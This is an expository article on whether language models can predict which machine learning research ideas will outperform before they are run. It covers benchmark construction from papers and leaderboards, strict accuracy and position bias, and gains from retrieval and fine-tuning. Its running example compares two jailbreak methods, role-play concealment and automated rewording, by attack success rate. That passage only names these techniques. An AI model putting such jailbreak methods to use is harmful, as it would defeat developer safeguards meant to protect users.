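# Predicting which machine learning research ideas will outperform before they are implemented

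## The problem: choosing between methods nobody has run

In machine learning, research outcome prediction means predicting which of several proposed methods will score best before anyone writes the code or runs the experiment. Researchers do this informally whenever they decide what to work on next. Since 2025, a small number of studies have measured how often language models (programs trained on a very large body of text to continue it, which now also follow written instructions) make these predictions correctly.

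Jailbreaking a language model means getting it to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. One jailbreaking method might hide the harmful request inside a role-play, while another might have a second model reword the request until a version works. Both can be tested on three benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test problems that allow different methods to be compared. The metric is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the jailbreak works. The problem is to predict, before anyone has compared the two methods, which will have the higher attack success rate on at least two of the three benchmarks.

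*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with a question of this kind. The question has an objective answer, which somebody can find by running both methods and checking six numbers. That can take weeks, and the aim is to make a decent guess before then.

### The task

Wen and colleagues give the predictor a research goal, which is a list of benchmarks with a metric for each, and an idea pair, which is a written description of two methods for that goal with the results left out. Often one of the two is a baseline, an existing method that a new one has to beat. The predictor names a winner. The outcome label records which method really won, and it goes to the one that came out ahead on more of the benchmarks. If $s_k(A)$ is method A's score on benchmark $k$, with the sign flipped for metrics where lower is better,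 then A wins when

$$\#\{k : s_k(A) > s_k(B)\} > \#\{k : s_k(B) > s_k(A)\}.$$

Whether a higher score is better depends on the goal. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and someone building a defence wants a low one, so the same number can make a method the winner or the loser. The rule also ignores margins, so a jailbreak that wins two benchmarks by half a point and loses the third by thirty points still counts as the better of the pair.

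Other versions of the task change the input or the output. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies two complete programs and a written report on the dataset instead of two prose summaries. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) supplies a working program with its score, a proposed change and the code edit that implements it, and asks for the new score. Predicting a score is more useful than picking a winner because it distinguishes a gain of a tenth of a point from a gain of ten points, but it is also harder. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) has models rank candidates instead, because they forecast absolute scores unreliably in early trials.

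The predictor is a language model, sometimes combined with other components. The simplest option is prompting, which means giving an off-the-shelf model instructions and the two ideas and taking its answer, with no further training on this task. Fine-tuning continues the training of a released model on examples of the task, here pairs of past ideas labeled with their outcomes. With either method, whoever sets the test has to check the model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training text stops. If the paper with the answer came out before that date, it may have been in the training text, so a right answer is not evidence that the model can predict results.

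Such a question may not have a single answer, because a written idea leaves things open, and two people could build it differently and get different scores. Bansal and colleagues tested this on three small tasks by having two models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, each implement its own ideas and the other's. In 58 of 66 cases, the two versions scored within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other (measured against the spread of score changes on that task), and 25 scored exactly the same. Where the scores differed, some ideas had left a real choice to the implementer, such as which extra data to use, and some runs had failed in one version. These results are reassuring, but each idea was a single precise change to an existing program, and a two-page proposal for a new method leaves a lot more to the person who builds it.

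### What it costs to find out

Proposing methods now takes almost no effort. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model write 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics. Removing duplicates left only about 5% of these, but that is still some 200 distinct proposals per topic.

Executing an idea, which means implementing it and running it to obtain its measured score, is slow and expensive. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited researchers to each execute one idea, written by either a human expert or a language model, within three months. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, spending 103 hours on average. Wen and colleagues, who used 35 ideas from the same line of work, reported an average of 103.4 hours. The researchers were paid \$20 an hour plus a \$600 bonus, or roughly \$2,700 per idea before computing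 costs, and most industry researchers are paid more than that hourly rate. At 103 hours per idea, one person working full time would need about ten years to execute the 200 distinct proposals on a single topic.

These ideas were easy to run because they were all prompting methods, which need no model training, and the 2024 study had limited them to projects feasible in three months. Even so, the people executing them had to change about three details per idea, such as the dataset or the model tested, and Si and colleagues dropped one project because the idea was too vague to build as written.

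Research agents now do some of that work. These are language-model systems that propose, code and run experiments in a loop, using each result to decide what to try next. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an automated executor that implements model-written ideas and runs the experiments in parallel. The experiments still take computing time. Zheng and colleagues cite runs of up to nine hours on MLE-bench, a collection of machine learning competition tasks that many research agents are tested on. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on 2,653 experiments that took 171,862 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The average was 65 chip-hours per experiment, but this varied widely by task, with about 16 for making a finished model run faster and about 400 for training a 7-billion-parameter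 model to write better code. Their pretraining experiments, where a model learns from scratch, used models of under 200 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Much of this spending goes on ideas that don't help. Bansal and colleagues asked three models for changes that would improve competition entries. The score went up for 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas, 62% of those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52% of Kimi K3's. The starting entries sat near the middle of the public leaderboard and had plenty of room to improve, so ideas tested against a strong baseline would probably help less often.

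At these prices, a forecast doesn't need to be very accurate to pay for itself. Suppose a lab has a hundred pairs of ideas and the budget to run one method from each. Choosing by coin toss would pick the better method about 50 times. A predictor that is right 65% of the time would pick it about 65 times, with a hundred or so queries. The benefit shrinks if most of the pairs are near-ties, where a wrong choice makes little difference, and it disappears if the predictor only picks the methods the researchers would have chosen anyway.

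### Novelty, acceptance and preference

A research idea can be good in several ways besides outperforming other ideas on benchmarks, and researchers have built tests for most of them.

One question is whether the idea is new or exciting. In the 2024 study, 79 reviewers scored ideas from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and rated the AI ideas more novel than the experts'. In the execution study, the AI ideas averaged 6.0 for effectiveness before anyone ran them, and the human ideas averaged 4.8. After execution, reviewers gave the AI ideas 4.1 and the human ideas 4.8 again. Ratings before and after execution mostly correlated weakly, and for the AI ideas, excitement ratings correlated negatively. One reviewer of an unexecuted idea for reducing social bias wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and then judged it on the assumption that the experiments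 would succeed.

Forty-three prompting projects provide limited evidence. The lead that human ideas held after execution was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, and the later ratings were reviewers' opinions of the results rather than the results themselves. But the projects do show that an idea that reads well can do badly when somebody builds it. The AI ideas' scores fell by a large amount after execution, and by significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure used in both rounds.

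Predicting whether a paper will be accepted or cited is also different from predicting whether its method will outperform others. Si and colleagues wanted an automatic ranker to sort their 4,000 ideas per topic, so they tested candidates on pairs of submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where only one of each pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to predict which had more citations. In one of their worked examples, the model correctly picks a paper on an optimisation algorithm, on the grounds that such algorithms stay useful longer than recipes for synthetic data. That is a sensible reason to expect more citations, but it doesn't help predict whether the algorithm beats its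 rivals. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, fine-tuned models on journals' publication decisions and tested them on research pitches in management, where there is usually no benchmark to run.

Proposals can also be compared by expert preference. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and labelled each pair by which proposal experienced researchers had scored higher. This is reasonable because much of safety research concerns future systems and has no score to measure. But unlike a measured attack success rate, these labels can change when researchers discuss them. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% after they had discussed them in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only judgements marked as strongly confident, and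 to 77% in the final set, which also required a clear gap between the two scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, sort the field along similar lines and complain that most tests of research judgement are retrospective, using finished papers, or rely on expert preference. Their own test is scored on the measured results of a whole series of experiments. The model or human expert designs each experiment in light of the last, and a fixed coding agent implements it. Doing well requires thinking of ideas to test and interpreting the results correctly, as well as picking the better of two candidates.

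Testing ideas on three benchmarks gives the forecast a right answer that doesn't depend on who is judging, though winning on them doesn't make an idea important.

### From architecture search to research agents

Efforts to predict a model's performance without training it predate today's language models. They began in neural architecture search, the automated search for a good layout of a neural network's layers, where the first methods trained thousands of networks to completion just to compare them. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023) describes how Peephole, in 2017, and later TAPAS encoded an untrained network's layers as lists of numbers, from which a second network predicted the final accuracy. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) compares 31 performance predictors, which it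 defines broadly as any function that predicts the final accuracy or ranking of architectures without fully training them.

These older predictors worked on designs from a fixed set. One of the standard search spaces that White and colleagues used contains 15,625 architectures, each a small graph with one of five operations on every edge. A predictor like that can't be applied to the jailbreaking question. The most common kind often needed hundreds of fully trained networks before it could make its first prediction, but each prediction after that typically took less than a second. Fine-tuning a language model on past idea pairs also relies on many completed experiments to make later predictions fast, but researchers have already run those experiments for their published papers.

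Si, Yang and Hashimoto released their study of AI-generated ideas in September 2024. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues posted the first dedicated benchmark for predicting which of two methods will win, built from ideas and results in conference papers. In the execution study, which appeared the same month, Si and colleagues called for models that estimate an idea's effectiveness without a full implementation. In September 2025, Park, Mendes and colleagues instead held the model fixed in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* and asked what it would score on a new benchmark, given only a description.

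In 2026 the work moved to research agents, where the predictor chooses what to run next. In January, Zheng and colleagues built an agent that predicts before it executes. In August, Foster and colleagues used a language model inside an agent to pick one candidate from a batch. In October, Bansal and colleagues reported numerical forecasts, Wang and colleagues tested whether records from one research setting help prediction in another, and *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) described a model trained on real executions to pick the better of two programs.

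## Making test questions and scoring the answers

Testing a predictor takes hundreds of idea pairs with known winners. Running new experiments to find those winners would be impractical. At 103 hours per idea, executing one new method for each of the 1,585 pairs in Wen and colleagues' test set would take about 163,000 hours, or roughly 80 years of full-time work for one person. Test builders therefore take their answers from published experiments that other researchers ran for other purposes.

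Wen and colleagues made their test questions from the results tables of conference papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used leaderboards, which are public tables ranking methods by their score on one benchmark. Both groups score answers by the same rule, but Wen and colleagues treat a score near 50% as random guessing, while Mule and colleagues put random guessing at 25%. Off-the-shelf models seem much better at prediction if the 25% figure is right.

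### From a conference paper to an idea pair

Wen and colleagues started with papers from ten conferences in language processing, general machine learning, computer vision and robotics, mostly from the previous two years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, did most of the reading. The first step was to filter out non-empirical papers, which for them included papers about "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. The model then extracted the research goal, the names of the methods and their scores from each remaining paper.

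Next the model summarised each method, under instructions to leave out every result. Papers describe their own method at length but often describe baselines briefly and sometimes unfairly, and a predictor could have identified a baseline by its short description. So Wen and colleagues looked up the reference for each baseline, downloaded the original paper and had the model summarise that. They discarded any method whose reference they couldn't find, and some of the simplest baselines, such as just asking the model the question, may have no paper to cite.

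They paired two methods only if the same paper tested both. LoRA and prompt tuning, for example, both adapt a large model by training a small number of parameters. If LoRA's score comes from one paper and prompt tuning's from another, the difference might come from how many parameters each team trained or how it prepared its data. A team that tests both methods in one paper would normally keep these the same.

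Finally, Wen and colleagues label each pair with the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. They drop ties and any pair tested on fewer than three benchmarks. The remaining pairs average a little over three benchmarks each.

Voting over several benchmarks removes some noise. If each benchmark had an independent 10% chance of favoring the wrong method, a majority of three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But benchmarks in one paper tend to have the same biases. If the authors spent a month tuning their own method and ran the baseline with its default settings, their method gets an unfair advantage on all three benchmarks, which voting doesn't remove.

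### Checking the labels by hand

The model that reads the papers makes enough mistakes that Wen and colleagues paid 16 computer science and electronic engineering students to check the test pairs against the original papers. The most common mistake was getting the direction of a metric backwards, which can reverse the label. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, but the model reading the papers sometimes recorded higher as better. Attack success rate is even easier to get wrong because attackers want it high and defenders want it low.

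The students also found scores that appeared nowhere in the paper, and metric names that the model had recorded as benchmark names. In some pairs, one "idea" was not meant to compete, because the paper used it with an unfair set-up to show the highest or lowest score one could expect. The students rewrote what they could and removed the rest.

Students earned \$5 for each check. If a second student later found a check wrong, the first lost \$3 and the second gained \$3. Wen and colleagues ran four rounds of cross-checking, each on 400 randomly chosen examples, and the share of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% (10 of 400) in the last. If the last sample was typical, about 40 of the 1,585 test labels are still wrong, too few to matter much for any comparison in this field.

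The training labels are probably much worse, because nobody checked the 6,000 training pairs, while the 11% remained even after one student had gone through the examples. Bad training labels make the task harder to learn, but they can't inflate a score on a clean test.

### The June 2024 split

Wen and colleagues split the pairs at 1 June 2024, which they give as the knowledge cut-off of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they fine-tuned. They had 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and their abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, lists the same numbers. The test set seems to exist in more than one version, because Mule and colleagues later obtained it from Wen and colleagues and tested on 1,750 pairs. Scores from the two papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

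Every test pair includes at least one method published after the cut-off. This strongly protects against a model remembering the answer, provided the publication date is when the paper first appeared online. Researchers often post a paper months before presenting it at a conference, so a paper presented in July 2024 could easily have been public that spring.

The other method in a pair can be much older, so a model may recognise only one of the two descriptions and use that to identify the paper's own method.

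Descriptions taken from published papers also contain hindsight, which a date split can't remove. Researchers write up a method after running it, when they have already dropped the components that hurt, chosen the settings that helped and found an explanation that fits the results. Deleting the numbers doesn't remove this hindsight. Somebody deciding whether to run an idea has an earlier and vaguer version of it, like the proposals in Si and colleagues' execution study. Published pairs are therefore probably easier to predict, though nobody has measured by how much.

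### Pairs from leaderboards

Mule and colleagues collected 1,918 leaderboards from Papers with Code, a website of benchmark results, shortly before it shut down. Each entry links to a paper, but some of these papers only report a score for a method someone else invented, so the team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to trace each method to the paper that introduced it. Two language-processing experts settled the cases where the model had low confidence. A language model then wrote a research goal for each leaderboard and a description of each method, leaving out results, comparisons and names.

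The researchers checked the test descriptions by hand and found about 4% incomplete and about 8% incorrect. The mistakes ranged from a wrong output size to a whole component the original method didn't have. They fixed the small mistakes and removed the methods whose descriptions were completely wrong.

A leaderboard gives a rank, but first and second place may be a hair apart on one board and ten points apart on another. Mule and colleagues therefore rescaled every score. If $m_i$ is a method's result on some metric, its normalised score is

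$$s_i = \frac{m_i - m_{\min}}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}},$$

so the best entry gets 1 and the worst gets 0, with the scale reversed where lower is better. About 85% of their benchmarks have only one metric, and for the others they averaged the normalised scores. They then measured the gap between two methods in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread of scores on that leaderboard:

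$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{|s_i - s_j|}{\sigma}.$$

On a leaderboard where accuracy runs from 60% to 90%, a method at 84% has a normalised score of 0.8 and one at 75% has 0.5. If the standard deviation of the normalised scores is 0.3, the two methods are one standard deviation apart.

The dataset contains only pairs whose gap falls in one of three ranges: 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations ("hard"), 1.8 to 2.2 ("medium") and 2.8 to 3.2 ("easy"). Of the 11,488 pairs, 6,614 are hard, 3,745 medium and 1,129 easy. The test set has 869 of them.

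The names "easy", "medium" and "hard" describe the size of the gap, and a big gap isn't necessarily easy to foresee. GPT-5, an OpenAI model tested off the shelf, scored 62% on the hard pairs, 61% on the medium ones and 56% on the easy ones at its highest reasoning setting. Only 91 test pairs are in the easy group, so the lower score there may be chance. Still, if GPT-5 was weighing up the methods, it is strange that a gap three times as large didn't help.

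To split their main dataset, Mule and colleagues grouped each leaderboard's methods by year, then put about four-fifths of each group into the training set and the rest into the test set. No method appears in both sets, but the two cover the same years, and a model released in 2025 could have been trained on text about nearly all the methods.

### One paper or many

Comparing methods across papers can mean comparing systems that differ in several ways at once. One of Mule and colleagues' examples comes from OpenBookQA, a benchmark of elementary science questions. It compares a question-answering system that was trained for the task and reasons over a graph of linked facts with a general language model that has 66 billion parameters and sees one worked example before it answers. The graph system did better. The graph may have helped, but the two systems also differ in size, training data and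 whether they were trained on this kind of question. A researcher deciding whether to add a graph to a system would learn little from the result.

A comparison within one paper is usually closer to what that researcher wants to know, but the paper's authors choose which baselines to run and how hard to tune them. They want their own method to win, and they know it better than anyone else does. Even honest authors may spend a month tuning their method and an afternoon tuning the baseline, which is enough to bias the outcome label in their method's favor.

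Leaderboard comparisons are less prone to this, because each method's score often comes from people who wanted that method to do well. They also let Mule and colleagues ask about one benchmark at a time. One audio classification method ranked first on one of their leaderboards but much lower on another, a difference that a majority vote across benchmarks would have hidden.

Pairs drawn from the same leaderboard are not independent. A board with 40 entries contains 780 possible pairs, and a single dominant method appears in 39 of them, so a predictor that correctly favors that method gets credit for it repeatedly. One benchmark of short Python problems supplied 864 of the 11,488 pairs, but they provide far less evidence than 864 independent pairs would. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when one conference paper yields several pairs.

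The lack of a date split is the more serious weakness of the leaderboard pairs, because a predictor can recognise well-known methods even with the names removed. In the OpenBookQA example, the description of the 66-billion-parameter model mentions no company, but the predictor's written reasoning compares it to "the one from Meta". The predictor had recognised the model from its architecture and list of training data.

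A model could answer a comparison question from memory if it remembered the two methods' scores, or even just that one method was famous for doing well. Papers often repeat the scores of popular methods on popular benchmarks. Mule and colleagues argue that memory is unlikely to explain a model's good results on these questions because it would have to store a huge number of benchmark-specific comparisons, but a model that remembers the scores doesn't need to store the comparisons.

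They also built a second test that guards against this better. It has 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards outside language processing, all with results reported in 2024 or later. GPT-5 scored 46% on this test, compared with 61% on the main one. Memory may explain part of the drop, but the new test also covers different fields and keeps the close pairs that the main test leaves out. Some of its entries predate GPT-5's cut-off, which they give as September 2024. On the 52 pairs where every paper dates from 2025 or later, GPT-5 scored 48%, but with so few pairs that number could easily be off by ten points.

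### What never gets into the data

Both datasets share a problem that neither way of pairing can fix: ideas that fail rarely become papers.

Test questions drawn from published papers very likely overstate how often new ideas win, because researchers publish a larger share of their successes than of their failures. Suppose a hypothetical research group tries 100 new ideas against a good baseline, and 20 win. The group publishes 18 of the winners and two of the losers, so the new idea wins in 90% of the published comparisons. A predictor that always picks the new idea would score 90% on a test built from those papers. If the group used it to decide what to run next, it would score only 20%, assuming new ideas kept winning at the same rate.

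Leaderboards show a similar pattern. In Mule and colleagues' training data, the newer method won 57% of pairs, the older one won 18%, and the remaining 25% compared methods from the same year. The newer method therefore won about three-quarters of the pairs whose years differed. They attribute this to real progress, which surely explains some of it. But a new method that did worse than existing ones would often never have reached the leaderboard, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often new ideas work when first tried.

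Wen and colleagues filtered out "rethinking" papers, which may make this worse. Such papers often re-examine a popular method and find that a well-tuned simple baseline does just as well. They are one of the few kinds of paper that report failures, and a test of research judgement would benefit from including more of them.

Both datasets drop ties, so a forecaster can't answer that it doesn't matter which method to run, even though that is the most useful forecast when two methods are about equally good. Wen and colleagues' rule also leaves most near-ties in the data, because with three benchmarks one method nearly always wins at least two. If two methods are really equal, their label is random. If a fifth of the pairs were like this, even a perfect judge of methods would average only 90%.

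Mule and colleagues go to the other extreme. If scores on a leaderboard followed a bell curve, about 43% of all pairs would be less than 0.8 standard deviations apart, and only about 28% would fall inside the three windows. They also removed leaderboard entries until the normalised scores agreed with the published ranks, which excludes methods that do well on one metric and badly on another. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. On their second test, which kept such conflicts, GPT-5 scored 33% on the 51 pairs where the rank and the individual metric gave different winners, compared with 47% on the others.

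The missing close pairs matter more when a predictor is used to choose between similar ideas. Someone picking among twenty small changes to the same training script will mostly face small gaps in performance, and a score on widely separated pairs is weak evidence of how well the predictor will handle them. The missing pairs matter less to a lab choosing between two unrelated approaches, where the gap may well be large.

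### Asking twice

Language models asked to compare two texts are often influenced by which one comes first. Both groups therefore ask about every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. They score the predictor by strict accuracy, which gives credit for a pair only if the predictor names the right winner both times.

Strict accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the answer is right in both orders, so the expected score from guessing depends on how one guesses. Guessing at random each time gives 25%, since each of the two guesses has a one-in-two chance of being right. Picking one idea at random and keeping that choice after the swap gives 50%. Always picking whichever idea comes first gives 0%, because the swap guarantees one wrong answer per pair.

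All three know nothing about machine learning. They differ in consistency, the share of pairs for which they name the same idea in both orders. Strict accuracy is consistency multiplied by accuracy on the consistent pairs:

$$S = C \times A.$$

A guesser with no knowledge has an $A$ of 50%, so the chance level for strict accuracy is half the predictor's consistency. That is 25% for a predictor that is consistent half the time and 50% for one that never changes its answer, so no single chance level on a chart would be correct for every predictor.

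Favoring one position lowers the score further. A guesser who picks the first idea with probability $p$, independently each time, gets both answers right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 25% when $p$ is 50% and only 9% when $p$ is 90%. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 2.7% on Wen and colleagues' pairs when Mule and colleagues had it answer without reasoning first, about a ninth of what coin flips would be expected to score. It was mostly choosing by position. If it had instead been consistently picking the worse idea 97% of the time, reversing its answers would have made it the best predictor in the field.

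Mule and colleagues report how many of their test pairs each model answered consistently and how often it was right on those pairs, which separates consistency from accuracy. The last column below follows from their figures. When a model changes its answer because the order is swapped, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy over both orders is its strict accuracy plus half the share of inconsistent pairs.

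| Off-the-shelf model | Consistency | Accuracy on consistent pairs | Strict accuracy | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 29% | 69% | 20% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 58% | 30% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 68% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 89% | 69% | 61% | 67% |

GPT-5's strict accuracy is three times that of Qwen3-8B, but the two models are right equally often on the pairs they each answer consistently. This second comparison makes Qwen3-8B look better than it is, because the 29% of pairs it answered consistently are probably the more obvious ones, while GPT-5 was equally accurate over three times as many. Still, Qwen3-8B did better than chance on those pairs, which its strict accuracy of 20% obscures.

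This also weakens another of Mule and colleagues' arguments against memorisation, that untrained models score too low on the test to have memorised the answers. The models score low mainly because their answers are inconsistent, so a model could remember some of the results and still score 20%.

### Are off-the-shelf models only guessing?

Wen and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models do no better than random guessing. Their main evidence is GPT-4.1's strict accuracy, which they give as 51.4% in one place and 51.9% in another, even with retrieved papers. Under their scoring rule, however, a random guesser would score about 50% only if it never changed its answer when the order of the ideas changed.

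If GPT-4.1 was consistent on 90% of pairs, a score of 51.4% means it was right on 57% of those pairs. If it was consistent on 80%, it was right on 64% of them, and if it was consistent on 70%, it was right on 73%. Wen and colleagues don't give the consistency rate alongside the score, so readers can't tell from the score how accurate the model was on the pairs it answered consistently.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that consistency is unlikely to be close to 100%, and that 70% would not be unusual. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared pairs of responses containing advertising, and on average 31.4% of their judgements failed to hold up when the order changed. The most consistent model failed on 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports failure rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for the small Llama 3 8B on 1,120 pairs of answers.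 Judging adverts differs from judging research ideas, and the advert judges could also declare a tie, which gave them another way to be inconsistent.

Models differ in which position they prefer. Mule and colleagues mention models that prefer the first item, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which had models compare summaries of texts, they preferred the second. Of 908 cases where the order swayed Claude Haiku 4.5, it chose the second item both times in 794 and the first item both times in one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second item both times in 273 cases and the first in 27. Strict accuracy gives such answers zero whichever position the model prefers.

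The closest available comparison is GPT-5's 89% on research ideas, though GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and reasons at length before answering. If GPT-4.1's figure were also 89%, its accuracy on consistent pairs would be about 58%, modestly better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues' other results also fit poorly with a model that guesses at random once per pair and keeps that guess. On a subset of 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without retrieved papers. A model guessing this way should score within about four points of 50% on a set that size, so 42% is too low to be bad luck. Either GPT-4.1 changed its answer on many pairs, or it consistently preferred losing methods. The second explanation is plausible because new methods usually win in this test, and Wen and colleagues found that giving the model only the abstracts of related papers made it favour older ideas and lowered its score to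 38.8%.

GPT-4.1 off the shelf was therefore probably somewhat better than chance on these pairs, and "no better than random guessing" overstates the evidence. Its strict accuracy alone isn't enough to determine how much better it was. Beating chance wouldn't prove that it understood the methods, because a model that consistently picked the newer idea could score above 50% without reading much further.

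Strict accuracy also understates how useful a predictor is in practice. A lab can ask the model in both orders, follow the answer when the two agree and toss a coin when they don't. If the answers agree on 70% of pairs and are correct on 73% of those, the lab would choose the better method about 66% of the time, compared with a strict accuracy of 51%. The lab could also average the model's stated probabilities across the two orders. If the model gives idea A an 80% chance when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the average is 60%, which the lab can treat as a weak preference for A. Mule and colleagues average probabilities this way when they check whether their models' confidence matches their accuracy.

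The same arithmetic applies to the gains from training. When Mule and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their pairs, its strict accuracy rose from 20% to 77%. Its consistency rose from 29% to 94%, and its accuracy on consistent pairs rose from 69% to 82%. If only consistency had changed, strict accuracy would have reached about 65%, so much of the gain came from more consistent answers. Maintaining 69% accuracy over three times as many pairs would still have been an achievement, because the added pairs were the ones the model had previously answered inconsistently.

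## Building a predictor: prompting, retrieval and training

The simplest predictor is an off-the-shelf model with a good prompt. Wen and colleagues started with this approach, trying ten prompts and keeping the best one. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, did about as well as GPT-4.1 or slightly better. Wen and colleagues then added a search for related papers, which helped somewhat, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on past idea pairs, which helped a lot.

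### Looking up related papers

A researcher judging a new idea can often recall an older paper that tried something similar. Wen and colleagues built a retrieval loop to find such papers for the model.

The model first checks whether the research goal, the two ideas and any earlier search results give it enough information. If they don't, it writes a new query. Because at least one of the ideas is new, a search won't find a direct comparison, so the model looks for papers with transferable lessons, or splits the new idea into components and searches for each of them. For example, there may be several papers on role-play jailbreaks and several on automatic rewording, even if none combines the two.

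A search engine that accepts plain-language queries then returns the 15 most relevant preprints from before 1 June 2024. The model summarises each one with the query in mind and discards any summary it judges irrelevant. It then decides whether to search again.

Accuracy depended heavily on which text from each retrieved paper the model was given. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 had a strict accuracy (the share of pairs it got right in both orders) of 42.0% with no retrieval. Adding only the abstracts of the retrieved papers lowered this to 38.8%, while adding summaries of the whole papers raised it to 53.0%. Abstracts usually leave out ablations, which are experiments that remove one component of a method at a time to see how much each contributes, and a predictor needs these to judge a new idea by its components. Abstracts also tend to be favourable to the paper's own method, and the retrieved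 papers are all older than the new idea, which may be why the abstracts pushed the model towards the older method.

The date limit stops the search from finding the answer to a test question, but it may not do the same for the training pairs. Those all come from before June 2024, so the search could return the paper a training pair came from, and Wen and colleagues mention no stricter limit for them. If this happened often, fine-tuning would have taught the model partly to copy answers from the search results. Copying doesn't work on the test pairs, so this would have lowered the final score rather than inflated it.

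### Which baseline to compare with

Wen and colleagues report several scores for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning that are easy to confuse. On the 600-pair subset, it scored 42.0% without retrieval and 53.0% with it. For the full test set of 1,585 pairs, they report 51.9% with retrieval in the text, but the table that lists the fine-tuned models has 51.4% and doesn't mention retrieval. Mule and colleagues cite the 51.4% as a score with retrieval. The two full-set scores differ by about eight pairs, and 53.0% is well within the range expected from a subset of 600.

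The fine-tuned model also uses the retrieved papers, so its 77.0% should be compared with the roughly 51% achieved with retrieval before fine-tuning. Comparing it with the 42.0% achieved without retrieval would attribute the gain from retrieval to fine-tuning.

Wen and colleagues don't report results for a fine-tuned model without retrieval, so it isn't clear how much retrieval helps after fine-tuning. It added 11 points for a model without fine-tuning, but it may help less once a model has been trained on thousands of outcomes. The small models that Mule and colleagues trained didn't use retrieval, and the best of them still reached 67% on nearly the same test pairs.

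### Training on outcomes and training on reasoning

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 training pairs. For each pair, they gave it the research goal, the two ideas and the retrieved summaries, and trained it to output which idea performed better. Fine-tuning increased the number of test pairs it got right by about 400.

They also trained the model to reason before it answers. Nobody has a large collection of good written reasoning about which method will win, so they had GPT-4.1 produce its own. It wrote several chains of reasoning for each training pair, and they discarded the ones that ended in the wrong answer. They then trained it on one of the remaining chains for each pair, chosen either at random or by a language model. Accuracy was 48.0% with random selection and 47.8% with selection by a language model, both slightly worse than with no fine-tuning.

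The same method can work in mathematics, but it failed here. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1's reasoning was often unsound because the model's accuracy was close to chance. Keeping only the chains with right answers doesn't fix this, because a bad argument about two research ideas still picks the right winner about half the time. In mathematics, a wrong calculation rarely gives the right number.

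Mule and colleagues ran into the same problem with a stronger teacher. They prompted GPT-5 to reason about 2,125 training pairs and kept the 1,369 cases (64%) where it picked the winner. If GPT-5 answered some pairs reliably and picked at random on the rest, it would have answered about 29% reliably and another 36% correctly by chance, so more than half of the reasoning they kept would have reached the right answer by chance. Training Qwen3-8B on it gave a strict accuracy of 25.5%, against 25.3% for the same model reasoning without this training.

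There may also be a more mechanical reason. When a model trains on a long explanation followed by an answer, it is rewarded for matching every word, and the answer is only one word among hundreds. The model can get much better at imitating the style of the explanations while hardly improving at picking winners. Training on the label alone rewards it only for getting the answer right.

Bare labels helped GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, much less, and it rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and was trained on more recent research; GPT-3.5's training text stops in September 2021. They also take GPT-3.5's small gain as a sign that the dataset has no trivial shortcuts, since a weaker model could have learned those too.

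The second conclusion is too strong, because some shortcuts require knowledge. A model that has no information about a 2023 method can't easily identify it as newer than a 2022 one, so it would have difficulty learning that newer methods usually win. GPT-3.5's strict accuracy may also understate what it learned, if its answers often changed with the order. Something similar happened with one of the models that Mule and colleagues trained.

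### What an 8-billion-parameter model can learn

Mule and colleagues wanted a predictor that most research groups could run. They fine-tuned two open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on their pairs from public leaderboards. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and made one pass through the training data.

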